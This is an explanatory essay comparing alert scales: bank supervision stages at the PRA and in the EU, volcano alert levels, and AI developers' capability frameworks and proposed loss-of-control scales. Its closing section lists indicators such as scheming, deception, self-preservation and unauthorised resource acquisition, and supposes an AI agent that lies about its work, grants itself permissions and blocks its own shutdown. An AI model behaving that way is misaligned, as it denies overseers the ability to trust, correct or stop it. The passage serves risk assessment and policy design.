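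Supervisors ignore a firm's size when choosing its stage. A credit union and a large international bank that seem equally close to failing should be at the same stage, although the bank's failure would do far more harm. The PRA rates potential harm on a separate scale. It planned from the start to tell firms their position on that scale and to publish the number of firms in each category, according to CMS Law-Now. Firms can therefore know how much damage the PRA thinks their failure would do, but not how likely it thinks they are to fail.

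When the IMF examined the framework in 2016, supervisors had to review each firm's stage at least once a year and whenever circumstances changed. They discussed each firm mainly at an annual internal meeting, with a check six months later. Executive directors typically attended the meetings on the largest banks, and heads of department attended those on smaller ones. Risk specialists and others who do not supervise the firm day to day challenge the assessment. Assessments of the most important firms may also go to the Prudential Regulation Committee. The governor of the Bank of England chairs the committee, and most of its members come from outside the Bank.

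The PRA does use numerical thresholds, but to make supervisors look at a problem rather than to decide a firm's stage. In 2016 its computers sent an alert when a firm's data met certain criteria, such as a breach of the limits on large loans to a single borrower. Supervisors had five days to acknowledge the alert and ten to record what they would do, even if that was nothing. Senior staff could then inspect the record.

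### The case for judgment

The PRA's reliance on judgment is partly a reaction to the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised banks until 2013. Some called the FSA's approach "light touch", and the IMF found that before the financial crisis FSA supervisors had not always investigated emerging risks in depth. A bank could also have reassuring ratios and still be fragile. Northern Rock, for example, was meeting its capital requirements and announced a larger dividend in July 2007, less than two months before it needed emergency support from the Bank of England.

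Fixed ratios also encourage firms to stay just above the threshold. If managers know that restrictions begin at a capital ratio of 4%, they can aim for 4.1% by selling assets just before the reporting date or choosing accounting methods that postpone losses. This makes the ratio a less reliable sign of the firm's health. A supervisor who relies on judgment can treat the behaviour itself as a warning.

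But discretion lets managers try to influence the supervisor instead. The PRA tells firms not to treat their relationship with it "as a negotiation", though it generally discusses issues with them before deciding. Discretion also does nothing to overcome a supervisor's reluctance to act. In GAO's 1991 sample of American banks, supervisors usually knew about the problems and often chose to wait. An earlier IMF review had recommended a more formal system of early intervention in Britain, and the PIF was the response. It improves on unstructured discretion by giving supervisors a common vocabulary and regular occasions to act, but a supervisor who wants to wait can still leave a firm at stage 2.

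### Why the stage is secret

The PRA gives two reasons for not routinely disclosing its judgment. It wants investors and trading partners to assess firms for themselves, and it fears that disclosure could destabilise a firm under stress.

An announcement that a British bank had moved from stage 2 to stage 3 could start a run and turn a problem that the bank had time to fix into a failure, just as news of a failed liquidity test could start a run on an American bank. Zelmer (2019) warned in *Independent Review of the Prudential Supervision of The Co-operative Bank Plc* that digital runs can be fast and that services with access to customers' accounts might encourage customers to move money at the first sign of trouble.

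Secrecy also makes it easier for officials to act early. A supervisor who raises a firm's stage privately can lower it again if the concern proves unfounded, without harming the firm or having to explain a public false alarm. WHO has similar freedom with its internal grades for emergencies.

The reason for keeping a stage from the firm itself is less obvious. One possible advantage is that a listed bank might have to tell its shareholders if it knew it was at stage 4. Even so, managers can make a good guess from the PRA's published table. If supervisors have told a bank to replace directors and stop paying dividends, its managers can see that these are stage 3 measures.

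Outsiders sometimes get clues too. When the PRA imposes a requirement on a firm, it must publish whatever information it considers appropriate, unless, for example, that would be unfair to the firm. News that the PRA has ordered an independent expert's report reveals less. It does not show that the firm is in danger, because the PRA can order a report at any stage.

### What the IMF could examine

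The IMF's 2016 assessors had access that outside observers lack: they interviewed staff, watched demonstrations of the monitoring systems, and read internal assessments and letters to firms. They rated Britain "compliant" with the international standard on corrective powers, citing the five-stage framework as a more formal process for intervening. Their comments on that standard concern tools and procedures, and do not establish whether supervisors had moved particular firms to a higher stage in time.

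They were less satisfied with the evidence behind supervisors' judgments. Letters to firms generally described the main risks clearly, but a few did not make clear what the firm should do. At the largest banks, some loan reviews lasted only a few days and covered a limited number of files. For smaller firms, supervisors relied heavily on automated monitoring to find outliers. This method can miss a danger that many firms share, because no firm stands out when all are making the same risky loans.

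The IMF's *Banking Supervision and Issues in Financial Stability* (2022) reported that the PRA had since supervised smaller firms more intensively, but it recommended more frequent and deeper inspections and described the PRA's resources as stretched. It also found that the PRA had not yet used all its powers to hold senior managers to account.

These reviews provide fairly good evidence that staff use the framework, but little evidence about its accuracy. Measuring accuracy would require the dates on which firms changed stage and a record of what happened to all firms, including those that supervisors left at low stages. The number of firms at each stage would help only slightly, because it would not show whether the right firms were there.

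### The Co-operative Bank

The best-documented British case, the Co-operative Bank, began before the framework was introduced and continued after it. In August 2009 the bank merged with Britannia, a building society. The FSA had already found weaknesses in the combined bank through stress tests, and it approved the merger knowing the bank might need more capital.

| Date | What regulators knew or did | What the public could see |
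|---|---|---|
| August 2009 | Stress tests showed likely losses on loans | A merger that created a larger competitor |
| Mid-2011 | According to a critic, minutes showed grave concern | A bank interested in buying hundreds of Lloyds branches |
| January 2013 | The FSA set a capital buffer that the bank could not meet | Annual accounts for 2012 that claimed sufficient capital |
| June 2013 | The PRA had identified a capital shortfall | The bank announced a shortfall of £1.5 billion |

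The critic, Mark Taber, who campaigned for the bank's small investors, accused the regulator in Euromoney's *Andrew Bailey under pressure over Co-op crisis* of two years of "forbearance", or failing to enforce its requirements. Zelmer was more sympathetic. He thought the FSA had been right not to stop the bid for the Lloyds branches, but that its supervisors had pursued so many issues that they paid less attention to the more urgent problems of loan losses and capital.

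*The Co-operative Bank plc* (2015), an enforcement notice from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices firms' conduct, states that the bank had been short of its new capital buffer since 15 January 2013. It calls the 2012 accounts' claims about capital "false and misleading". For several months, therefore, investors who trusted the accounts thought much better of the bank than its supervisors did.

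Judging by the published definitions, the bank probably belonged at stage 3 or above when the PRA took over supervision in April 2013. It had too little capital for a severe downturn, and its future depended on finding more. But this inference relies on later documents, and nobody could have made it confidently from public information at the time.

The case also suggests that better information would not have been enough. In 2009 the authorities had no effective way to resolve a failing lender without public money, and they feared that Britannia's collapse would damage confidence in other building societies. If the Co-operative Bank had abandoned the merger, Zelmer wrote, it would have made a "stark, public statement" about Britannia's condition. Officials can respond to an alert level by closing a firm only if they have a workable way to close it. Zelmer thought the resolution powers introduced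 since had largely solved this problem for a single bank, but he was less sure about a crisis affecting many firms.

### The European Union's triggers

European law sets more explicit triggers for early intervention. A supervisor can intervene early when a bank breaches its requirements or is likely to do so in the near future. One sign of a likely breach may be capital less than 1.5 percentage points above the bank's requirement. For a bank that must hold 10%, this means capital below 11.5%, which could give supervisors some time to act before a breach.

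The trigger allows the supervisor to act, whereas prompt corrective action requires it to. The trigger also overlaps with ordinary supervision, because a separate European law lets supervisors demand more capital or restrict a bank's business when they have evidence of a likely breach within 12 months. Supervisors can therefore intervene early without formally using early intervention powers, so rare formal use would not prove that they had been inactive.

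The European Court of Auditors' *The operational efficiency of the ECB’s crisis management for banks* (2018) examined how well the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, handled banks in trouble, but could not determine whether it had intervened too seldom or too late. The ECB "refused to provide important evidence", according to BloombergQuint's *ECB Bank-Crisis Management Needs Improvement, Auditors Find*. The auditors could assess the design of the ECB's procedures but could not confirm that they worked efficiently in practice. Kevin Cardiff, who led the audit, called the situation "not satisfactory", according to EUobserver's *ECB withheld information on 'flawed' bank supervision*.

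The auditors did find weaknesses in the guidance to staff. They urged the ECB to develop its instructions for early intervention and to systematically use what it learned from banks' recovery plans, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECA special report* (2018). A later audit of the ECB's supervision of banks' credit risk recommended that the ECB use its full range of powers when necessary, Paperjam reported. The European experience shows that publishing a trigger does not make supervision transparent if auditors cannot see how officials respond when a bank reaches it.

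### Accountability after the event

The Treasury can order a review of the PRA's work, and the PRA reports to Parliament every year. These checks can be slow. The government promised an inquiry into the supervision of the Co-operative Bank in November 2013, but the Treasury minister Glen (2018) did not order it until March 2018, after the Financial Conduct Authority had finished its investigations. Zelmer's report appeared a year later, almost a decade after the merger. In September 2023, according to the Bank of England's *Independent Review of Co-operative Bank Supervision*, the PRA still expected to publish another update on its efforts to strengthen supervision.

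In January 2026 the PRA announced that it would move from an annual to a two-year supervisory cycle. Sam Woods, its chief executive, said in a Bank of England news release that the change would make the PRA's work more efficient and simplify firms' dealings with it. The new cycle for the formal meetings about larger firms was due to start on 1 March, according to RegAlert's *PRA to streamline supervision as part of 2026 priorities* (2026). Supervisors can still change a firm's stage between meetings if they notice a problem. But a longer cycle gives senior colleagues fewer fixed occasions to challenge a supervisor who has noticed a problem and not acted on it. It is also in tension with the IMF's advice to inspect firms more often.

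The PRA has good reason to keep a firm's current stage secret, but that reason weakens with time. It could publish each failed firm's stage history a few years after the failure, so that outsiders could see when supervisors recognised the danger and how they responded. This would carry little risk of a run, since the firm would no longer be taking deposits. Outsiders could spot missed failures more easily than false alarms, because the published record would exclude firms that recovered. Supervisors might also raise firms' stages too readily to avoid later criticism. An independent reviewer with confidential access to the whole record could check for both problems.

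## Volcano alert levels

Observatories can usually publish a volcano's alert level because doing so does not affect the volcano. The Bank of England keeps a firm's alert level secret partly because the news could start a run. The scientists who set a volcano's level seldom have the power to close a road or evacuate a town. Local or national officials make those decisions, and they may not act on a warning.

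### The American scales

Since 2006, the volcano observatories of the US Geological Survey (USGS) have used two four-level scales, one for people on the ground and one for aircraft. The table summarizes the definitions of the ground levels from the Alaska Volcano Observatory's *Volcano alert-levels characterize conditions at U.S. volcanoes*.

| Ground level | Usual aviation colour | State of the volcano |
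|---|---|---|
| Normal | Green | Typical background state, no eruption |
| Advisory | Yellow | Unrest above the known background level |
| Watch | Orange | Heightened or escalating unrest with a greater chance of eruption, or an eruption that poses limited hazards |
| Warning | Red | A hazardous eruption is imminent, under way or suspected |

The aviation definitions are similar but depend on ash. An eruption with little or no ash is Orange under the international code, which Avsec's *The New Zealand Volcanic Alert Level (VAL) System* reproduces. The two scales normally move together, but the USGS explains that a plume that drifts into air routes without dropping much ash on the ground could lead to a Watch alert for residents and a Red code for pilots.

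On 15 December 1989, a Boeing 747 flew into ash from Redoubt, a volcano in Alaska, and lost power in all four engines. It fell 4 kilometres before the crew restarted them, about 1 kilometre above the nearby mountains. *Volcano alert level systems* (Fearnley and Beaven, 2018) quotes an email from the head of the Alaska observatory, who proposed a four-colour code for the airlines after the incident. At a meeting, his colleagues expanded the idea into a six-by-six grid to satisfy every speciality, but they went back to four colours afterwards. The International Civil Aviation Organisation adopted the code in 2005.

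Watch and Orange can each mean either that an eruption may be coming or that a minor one is in progress. One commercial pilot flying from Alaska to Hawaii while Kilauea was at Orange expected a diversion, because his experience in Alaska led him to think the volcano might soon produce ash. Kilauea was already erupting, but with so little ash that it affected only low-level flights close to the volcano.

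Fearnley and Beaven heard this story during a study based on 93 interviews with American observatory staff and users of their alerts. Before 2006 the observatories used three different ground scales. The reasons for replacing them were mostly administrative: the new aviation code, federal emergency policy after the attacks of 11 September, the states' need for consistent terms, and the survey's wish to send a clearer message. A single scale is easier to learn, but it covers only eruptions and the unrest before them, so several observatories keep separate alerts for gas, mudflows or other local hazards.

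The researchers found that the standard scale worked largely because of the telephone calls that went with it. When an observatory changes a level, staff call the main agencies in a set order and explain why. The researchers advise against further standardisation and want scientists and officials to spend more time planning together before a crisis.

### A scale without forecasts

New Zealand's scale, which GeoNet, the country's hazard-monitoring service, publishes, has six levels.

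| Level | Activity |
|---|---|
| 0 | No unrest |
| 1 | Minor unrest |
| 2 | Moderate to heightened unrest |
| 3 | Minor eruption |
| 4 | Moderate eruption |
| 5 | Major eruption |

GNS Science, a government research institute, sets the level according to the volcano's current activity. An eruption can happen at any level, even 0. GNS Science raises the level to 3, 4 or 5 only after an eruption begins, so the change comes too late to warn people at the crater.

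Potter, Jolly and colleagues (2014), in *Communicating the status of volcanic activity*, describe how the institute arrived at this design. Potter interviewed 19 scientists and 13 users of the alerts, and watched the scientists at work for about three years. Many people in both groups wanted the scale to include forecasts. Others thought forecasts were too uncertain and worried that the scientists would lose credibility if the volcano did not erupt. A forecast would also need a time frame and a likely eruption size, which are hard to express in terms that suit every volcano. Current activity is easier to establish and leaves less room for personal judgment.

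The institute left forecasts to the written bulletins that accompany the levels, so an observatory could forecast an imminent eruption in a bulletin while the level stayed at 1. This is a weak point in the design, because some users told Potter that they often skipped a bulletin if the level had not changed. The July 2014 revision eased the problem by adding a second level of unrest, which let scientists signal growing concern before an eruption began.

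Other countries use different systems. In Japan, the levels specify which areas are dangerous and what people there should do. At the volcano Popocatépetl, Mexico has used seven levels for officials and three colours for the public.

### How scientists choose a level

Rising magma causes earthquakes by breaking rock, makes the ground swell, and releases gases such as sulphur dioxide. Observatories track all three signs, but the signs can appear years before an eruption or without one. In September 2015 the USGS raised Mauna Loa in Hawaii to Advisory after months of earthquakes and ground movement (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *The art (and science) of assigning volcano alerts levels*, 2015). The volcano did not erupt until November 2022.

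Staff at GNS Science discuss the evidence and vote on the alert level. Potter and colleagues found that when activity was close to a threshold, some scientists hesitated to vote for a higher level because they feared a false alarm or thought officials would overreact. Others voted to raise it as a precaution. So the level depended partly on how voters expected other people to respond, although the scale describes only the volcano.

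Formal expert elicitation makes such judgments easier to inspect. Scientists used one version on the Caribbean island of Montserrat after its volcano began erupting in 1995. In it, experts first answer test questions whose answers the organisers know, giving ranges instead of single figures. Experts are well calibrated if their 90% ranges contain the true answer about nine times in ten. Those whose ranges are both well calibrated and narrow get more weight.

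Suppose three experts estimate the chance that rising magma at an imaginary volcano will erupt within a month. The first has a weight of 0.7 and says 20%, the second has 0.2 and says 40%, and the third has 0.1 and says 80%. Their combined estimate is

0.7 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% + 0.1 × 80% = 30%.

A simple average would have been 47%. The weights depend on proven skill rather than confidence or seniority, but an expert who does well on the test questions may still misjudge a volcano that behaves in a new way.

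A probability tree breaks the larger question into steps like this one. Suppose the experts also think there is a 50% chance that magma is rising. If the magma erupts, there is a 20% chance that the eruption is large, and a large eruption has a 50% chance of sending a flow of hot gas and rock into the valley where a town stands. If no magma is rising, there is still a 10% chance that heated groundwater causes a steam explosion.

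| What happens within a month | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Large eruption, flow reaches the town | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 1.5% |
| Large eruption, flow misses the town | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 1.5% |
| Small eruption | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 12% |
| Magma rises but does not erupt | 0.5 × 0.7 | 35% |
| Steam explosion without new magma | 0.5 × 0.1 | 5% |
| No magma and no explosion | 0.5 × 0.9 | 45% |

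Under the rule used for the flood boards, evacuating the town for the month is worthwhile on average if it costs less than 1.5% of the loss it would avert. Visitors at the crater face a 20% chance of some kind of eruption, so closing the crater is justified at a much higher cost relative to the loss. A single alert level would hide this difference. If gas measurements then proved that magma was rising, the probability at the first step would rise from 50% to 100%, and the town's risk would double to 3%.

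### Guadeloupe, 1976

In July 1976 steam explosions began at La Soufrière, a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe. Scientists quarrelled in the press over whether fresh magma was rising. Robert Brousse reported fresh volcanic glass in the ash, which would have been a sign of magma, and Claude Allègre, director of the Paris institute responsible for the monitoring, took the danger seriously. Haroun Tazieff, the institute's head of volcanology, insisted that the explosions were only steam and that the population was safe.

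On 15 August the prefect, the French state's representative on the island, ordered about 73,000 people to leave. He had to consider the 1902 eruption on neighbouring Martinique, which had killed some 28,000. The evacuation lasted more than three months. The steam explosions continued into 1977, but the feared eruption never came and nobody was killed. Later analysis found that the glass was not fresh, but by then Tazieff had lost his post.

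The evacuation was a false alarm, but it was not necessarily a mistake. Tazieff and his opponents disagreed mainly about the first step of the tree, whether magma was rising, and the prefect had to choose between rival experts who each sounded certain. If they had written down their probabilities, he could have seen how much depended on whether magma was rising and which measurements might settle it.

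### Nevado del Ruiz, 1985

Nevado del Ruiz, an ice-capped volcano in Colombia, began to show unrest in late 1984. In early October 1985, geologists completed a hazard map that showed the town of Armero in the path of possible mudflows. Some officials and journalists thought the map was alarmist, and an evacuation would have been expensive.

Ash fell on Armero on the afternoon of 13 November. Regional officials discussed evacuating the town, but no effective order reached its residents, who were told to stay calm. The main eruption came shortly after nine that evening and melted part of the ice. Mudflows reached Armero about two and a half hours later. Around 23,000 people died, most of them in the town, though many could have walked to higher ground before the mudflows arrived.

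Barry Voight, an American volcanologist who later reconstructed the decisions, concluded that the science had been good enough and that misjudgment and indecision had caused the disaster. In his view, the authorities had been unwilling to accept the consequences of an early evacuation or a false alarm. However, the geologists could say where the mud would go but not on which day, which gave officials a reason to wait.

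Neither Guadeloupe nor Armero had a modern alert scale. Observatories designed most of today's scales in the late 1980s and early 1990s, according to *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises* (Winson, Costa and colleagues, 2014).

### Pinatubo, 1991

Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines had been quiet for about 500 years when steam explosions began on 2 April 1991. In May, scientists from the Philippine Institute of Volcanology and Seismology (PHIVOLCS) and the USGS jointly introduced a five-level alert scale that included forecasts. Level 3 meant that an eruption was possible within two weeks if the trend continued, and level 4 meant that one was possible within 24 hours.

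| Date in 1991 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May | The team introduces the scale |
| 5 June | Level 3 |
| 7 June | Level 4 |
| 9 June | Level 5, eruption in progress |
| 10 June | About 14,500 people leave Clark Air Base, a large American base near the volcano |
| 15 June | The main eruption, one of the largest of the 20th century |

As the level rose, officials widened the evacuation zone in stages from 10 kilometres to 40. After activity declined, the scale required the scientists to wait a week before lowering the level from 4 to 3 and 72 hours before lowering it from 3 to 2, because volcanoes sometimes fall quiet just before they erupt.

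The eruption still killed about 300 people, most of them when roofs collapsed under rain-soaked ash, and hundreds more died later from mudflows and from disease in evacuation camps. The two agencies estimated that the forecasts had saved at least 5,000 lives. The scientists had also shown officials a video of what eruptions do to people and towns, so that those who had to act on the alert levels would understand what they meant. But they were lucky that the unrest grew fairly steadily and that the eruption came before evacuees and officials lost patience.

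### Whakaari, 2019

Whakaari, also called White Island, is a volcano off New Zealand's North Island that was popular for day trips. GNS Science raised its alert level from 1 to 2 on 18 November 2019, and tours continued. Forty-seven people were on the island when it erupted on 9 December, and 22 of them died.

Level 2 was the highest level available before an eruption, so the scientists could not have raised it further without changing what the scale measured. They raised it to 4 after the eruption and lowered it to 3 later that day. The Business Standard's *Why New Zealand's volcano alerts aren't forecasts* reports that they lowered it again that week while warning that another eruption was increasingly likely. Both the lower level and the warning were correct, since the level described the volcano's activity at the time, but many observers were understandably confused.

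The institute had no power to stop the tours, and no rule required the operators to stop at level 2. Responsibility was still unclear years later. The company that licensed the tours was convicted of a safety offence in 2023, but the High Court overturned the conviction in 2025, finding that the company did not control the place where the tours operated.

Eastern Bay App's *A new eruptive episode at Whakaari/White Island* reports that scientists have for some time been unable to tell level 1 from level 2 because they lack live data from the island.

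### How often the level rose in time

Winson and colleagues compared alert levels with the start of 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries between 1990 and 2013.

| What happened to the level | Share of eruptions |
|---|---|
| Missed: no rise before the eruption or during it | 39% |
| Too late: it first rose after the eruption began | 39% |
| Premature: it rose, then fell before the eruption | 3% |
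| Almost: it rose beforehand, but not to a high enough level | 14% |
| Timely: it rose in steps to an appropriately high level | 5% |

The researchers count the last two groups, about 19% of eruptions, as appropriate. This figure makes the scientists' record look worse than it was, because 154 of the eruptions were small, and small steam explosions may give no detectable sign beforehand. For larger eruptions the share was about 30%. Better instruments also seem to help. The share was 14% at volcanoes with basic monitoring and 43% at those with good monitoring, but the researchers had only recent information about the equipment, and some instruments may have been installed after the eruptions.

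An appropriate alert is not always enough to protect people. The alert before the 2019 Whakaari eruption would probably count as almost appropriate, since the level was raised three weeks earlier, but people were still killed.

A third of the alerts that observatories issued ended without an eruption. The researchers also consider these appropriate because the unrest was real, and including them raises the share of appropriate alerts to 55%. They could not count the times when a volcano showed unrest, the observatory left the alert level unchanged and no eruption followed. The data therefore can't be used to calculate how often scientists were right not to raise the alert level.

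Winson and colleagues advise observatories to raise alert levels more freely because missed and late alerts far outnumber premature ones. That comparison leaves out alerts with no eruption, which also do harm. Still, 78% is a high rate of missed and late alerts, and the researchers suspect that fear of public alarm and lost tourism partly deters observatories from raising levels.

### Scientists, officials and local economies

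Most countries separate assessing a volcano from deciding what people should do. GNS Science, for example, gives no advice on evacuation. This is meant to protect scientists from political pressure and leave decisions about livelihoods to officials who answer to the public.

The Italian volcanologist Papale, in *Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels*, argues that alert levels undermine the separation between scientists' forecasts and officials' decisions. He points out that nature has no steps corresponding to yellow and orange, so the only purpose of dividing unrest into levels is to trigger actions. A scientist who raises the level has in effect made the officials' decision for them. Papale wants scientists to report probabilities and leave the decisions to officials, at least where a city is at risk. He accepts that levels can work well where precautions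 are cheap.

Volcano alert levels can depend on how many people are in danger. In one populous country, Winson and colleagues found appropriate alerts before 45% of eruptions where more than a million people lived within 30 kilometres, compared with about 21% elsewhere. At Sinabung in 2013, Indonesian scientists kept the level below the maximum because few people were in danger, even though ash rose 7 to 10 kilometres. They raised it to the maximum only when a collapse of the lava dome threatened communities. This was a sensible way to manage evacuations, but it meant the level no longer measured only the volcano's activity.

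Fearnley and Beaven reply that scientists who advise officials cannot confine themselves to science and should not try to. They want scientists and officials to work out together what the alert levels mean. American emergency managers told them they would rather have uncertain information than none. But interviewees also said the law discouraged observatories from issuing an alert until they were more certain, because an alert counted as a formal warning. One forest official recalled scientists and emergency managers debating the wording of a statement in 2004, when all he needed was a call to say that something had changed.

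Probabilities would not remove the pressure on scientists. Before the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, experts met to assess a series of tremors, and one official publicly reassured residents. The earthquake killed more than 300 people. A court convicted seven participants in the meeting of manslaughter, and an appeal court later cleared six of them. Publishing probabilities for particular places alongside the alert level still seems worthwhile, because visitors to Whakaari would have learned more from a figure for the crater than from "moderate to heightened unrest".

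Local businesses have good reason to dislike a raised level. In 1982 the USGS issued a hazard notice for Long Valley, California, which includes the ski resort of Mammoth Lakes. Property prices fell, residents blamed the survey, and no eruption followed. When the authorities built a second road out of town as an escape route, they named it the Mammoth Scenic Loop. The effect on prices may be general. *The potential economic impact of volcano alerts*, from the Society for Risk Analysis, describes a study suggesting that any prolonged level above Normal can depress local house prices. An observatory that keeps the level up for years therefore imposes costs even if nobody has to move.

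### Mayon, 2026

In the Philippines, scientists set the level and also recommend what to do. On the morning of 30 October 2026, Mayon sent ash 3 kilometres above its crater while at level 2. PHIVOLCS then raised it to level 3 and recommended evacuating the permanent danger zone, which extends 6 kilometres from the summit, according to SunStar's *Mayon Volcano raised to Alert Level 3 following eruption* (2026).

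The change to level 3 came after the explosion, too late to warn of it, but it did warn of a greater chance of lava and hot flows within days or weeks. Mayon has an open vent, through which magma can escape without first breaking much rock. In the study by Winson and colleagues, observatories missed 43% of eruptions at open-vent volcanoes, about twice the share at those with closed vents.

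## Alert ladders adopted or proposed for AI

So far, the AI alert ladders with practical consequences belong to the companies that build the models. A developer writes its own scale, tests its own models against it and decides what each level requires. The operator of an American nuclear plant also declares its own emergencies, but it needs the NRC's approval to weaken the scheme it uses to classify them. No American regulator has similar power over an AI developer's scale.

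Most of these scales are based on capability thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish policies that set these thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that only twelve had done so by December 2025.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches High if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and Critical if it could open up new ones.

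| Level | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or removes similar obstacles to large-scale attacks | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Safeguards before release |
| Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack | Fully automates AI research | Safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |

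The framework gives two tests for fully automated research. The leading indicator is a system that outperforms human research scientists. The lagging indicator is several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace, for example a new model generation every four weeks. At that pace, a company that waited three months for confirmation would have built about three more generations.

An internal safety advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision, and a board committee can overrule it.

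OpenAI first applied the Critical level in 2026. On 7 August it said it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased. On 1 September it declared that Astra had reached the level. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations, but limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

The declaration came 25 days after the first warning, whereas a nuclear shift manager has 15 minutes to declare an emergency. Testing a model takes longer than reading a gauge, so a delay of weeks may be reasonable, but outsiders cannot tell how much of that time OpenAI needed. The August statement also served as an intermediate alert, which WHO's members have declined to let the director-general issue.

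OpenAI's highest level, Critical, describes what a model can do, whereas General Emergency at a nuclear plant means an emergency is under way. OpenAI evidently considers release acceptable once the safeguards are good enough, so it could release the model two days after rating it Critical. The most important judgment was therefore about the safeguards, and OpenAI, which sells the model, made that judgment as well as the rating.

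Between the two announcements, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, described the reported move as part of a restructuring. The team reportedly closed in July, with senior staff moving to other teams to work on areas such as cyber and biological threats.

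An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had research leaders for each of its three risk areas, all reporting to its head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, treats the matter as disputed. In both OpenAI's account and the one it denies, specialists handle separate risks, but the accounts differ over whether a central team still exists. A central team matters because staff who work on a product may be reluctant to find it dangerous. Hart and Goldwater had a similar reason for wanting to separate assessing an attack from responding to it.

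### Anthropic's thresholds and its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, has capability thresholds for weapons and for AI research. In the 2025 versions, the lower weapons threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The lower research threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic.

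The higher research threshold was based on growth in the effective computing power used to train the world's most capable model, a measure that includes the effect of better algorithms. Anthropic estimated that this had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. A model would cross the threshold if it could lead to two years of such growth in a single year (35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000-fold).

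Anthropic's chief executive and its "responsible scaling officer" decided whether a model needed stronger safeguards. In May 2025 they applied a stricter set, ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but could not clearly rule it out. Applying stricter safeguards in such cases is sensible when tests are imprecise, because it places the burden of the company's uncertainty on the company itself.

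The original policy also committed Anthropic to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It cited collective action problems, in which a company that stops alone may let its competitors move ahead. METR's policy director worried that giving up "binary thresholds" could have a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually without forcing a decision.

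Anthropic's argument has some force, because AI developers have no equivalent of the arrangement that requires foreign regulators to match a country's countercyclical buffer. Without one, Anthropic might have abandoned a pledge to pause alone the first time it was tested. But removing the pledge also removed the policy's strongest response. According to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), the new version replaces the pledge with safety roadmaps and risk reports. Outsiders could learn more about the danger from these documents, but they do not commit Anthropic to stop.

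### Three scales from outside the companies

Company scales apply to one developer's models and give governments no common signal. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, July 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and that developers write and practise escalation protocols. It did not propose a scale.

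The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes adapting the "indications and warning" method that intelligence agencies use to watch for attacks. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets out when a national incident needs an international response. Mehta's proposal adapts the Basel bank rules to AI models that companies use internally, often before release.

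| | Institute for Security and Technology | Gomez and colleagues | Mehta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0 to 5 | Escalate, alert or no action | Tiers of safeguards, number not fixed |
| Triggers | Where and how often seven kinds of behaviour appear | Eight criteria, applied in order | Three scores for each model, plus an index for the whole industry |
| Who declares | Nobody named in the summary | Left open | A government coordinator |
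| What follows | Nothing set for each level in the summary | International mobilisation, or support and information | Isolation, audits and limits on wider use |
| Main precedents | Intelligence warnings | WHO's emergency rules and EU rules on computer failures in finance, among others | Basel capital buffers |

### Can anyone tell which level applies?

The institute's seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. Level 1 means such behaviour has appeared only in research. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in ordinary use, Level 3 a consistent pattern across several uses, and Level 4 widespread incidents. At Level 5, control has fundamentally failed and large-scale harm is occurring.

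The institute reports that all seven kinds of behaviour have already appeared in ordinary use as well as in experiments, so the world should be at Level 2 at least. Whether a higher level applies is harder to judge. If one company's AI agent lied about its work, gave itself extra permissions and blocked an attempt to shut it down, this would be an isolated incident, which suggests Level 2. But the definition of Level 4 lists "convergence of three or more indicators in a single case" alongside widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm, and does not specify whether one of the four is enough.

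The lower levels have the same weakness as the 2009 flu phases, because they measure how widespread a behaviour is, not how dangerous it is. A very capable model that tried to escape during a company's tests would count as Level 1 if nothing similar had happened outside research. The most serious warning about AI research automation may well come from inside a laboratory.

Gomez and colleagues offer a more usable procedure. An assessor first asks whether AI helped cause the incident and whether the incident is in scope. Three conditions then lead to immediate escalation:

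- A model has given expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Someone has taken the weights, the numbers that make a model work, of a model that could greatly help attackers without its safeguards.
- An AI system has evaded the control of its developer.

If none of these applies, the assessor considers whether the incident belongs to a pattern, whether it was a near miss, how severe the harm is, whether the harm can cross borders and whether it is reversible. The researchers chose these criteria from 27 candidates. They left out an actor's intentions, partly because these usually cannot be established quickly. WHO's rules likewise apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

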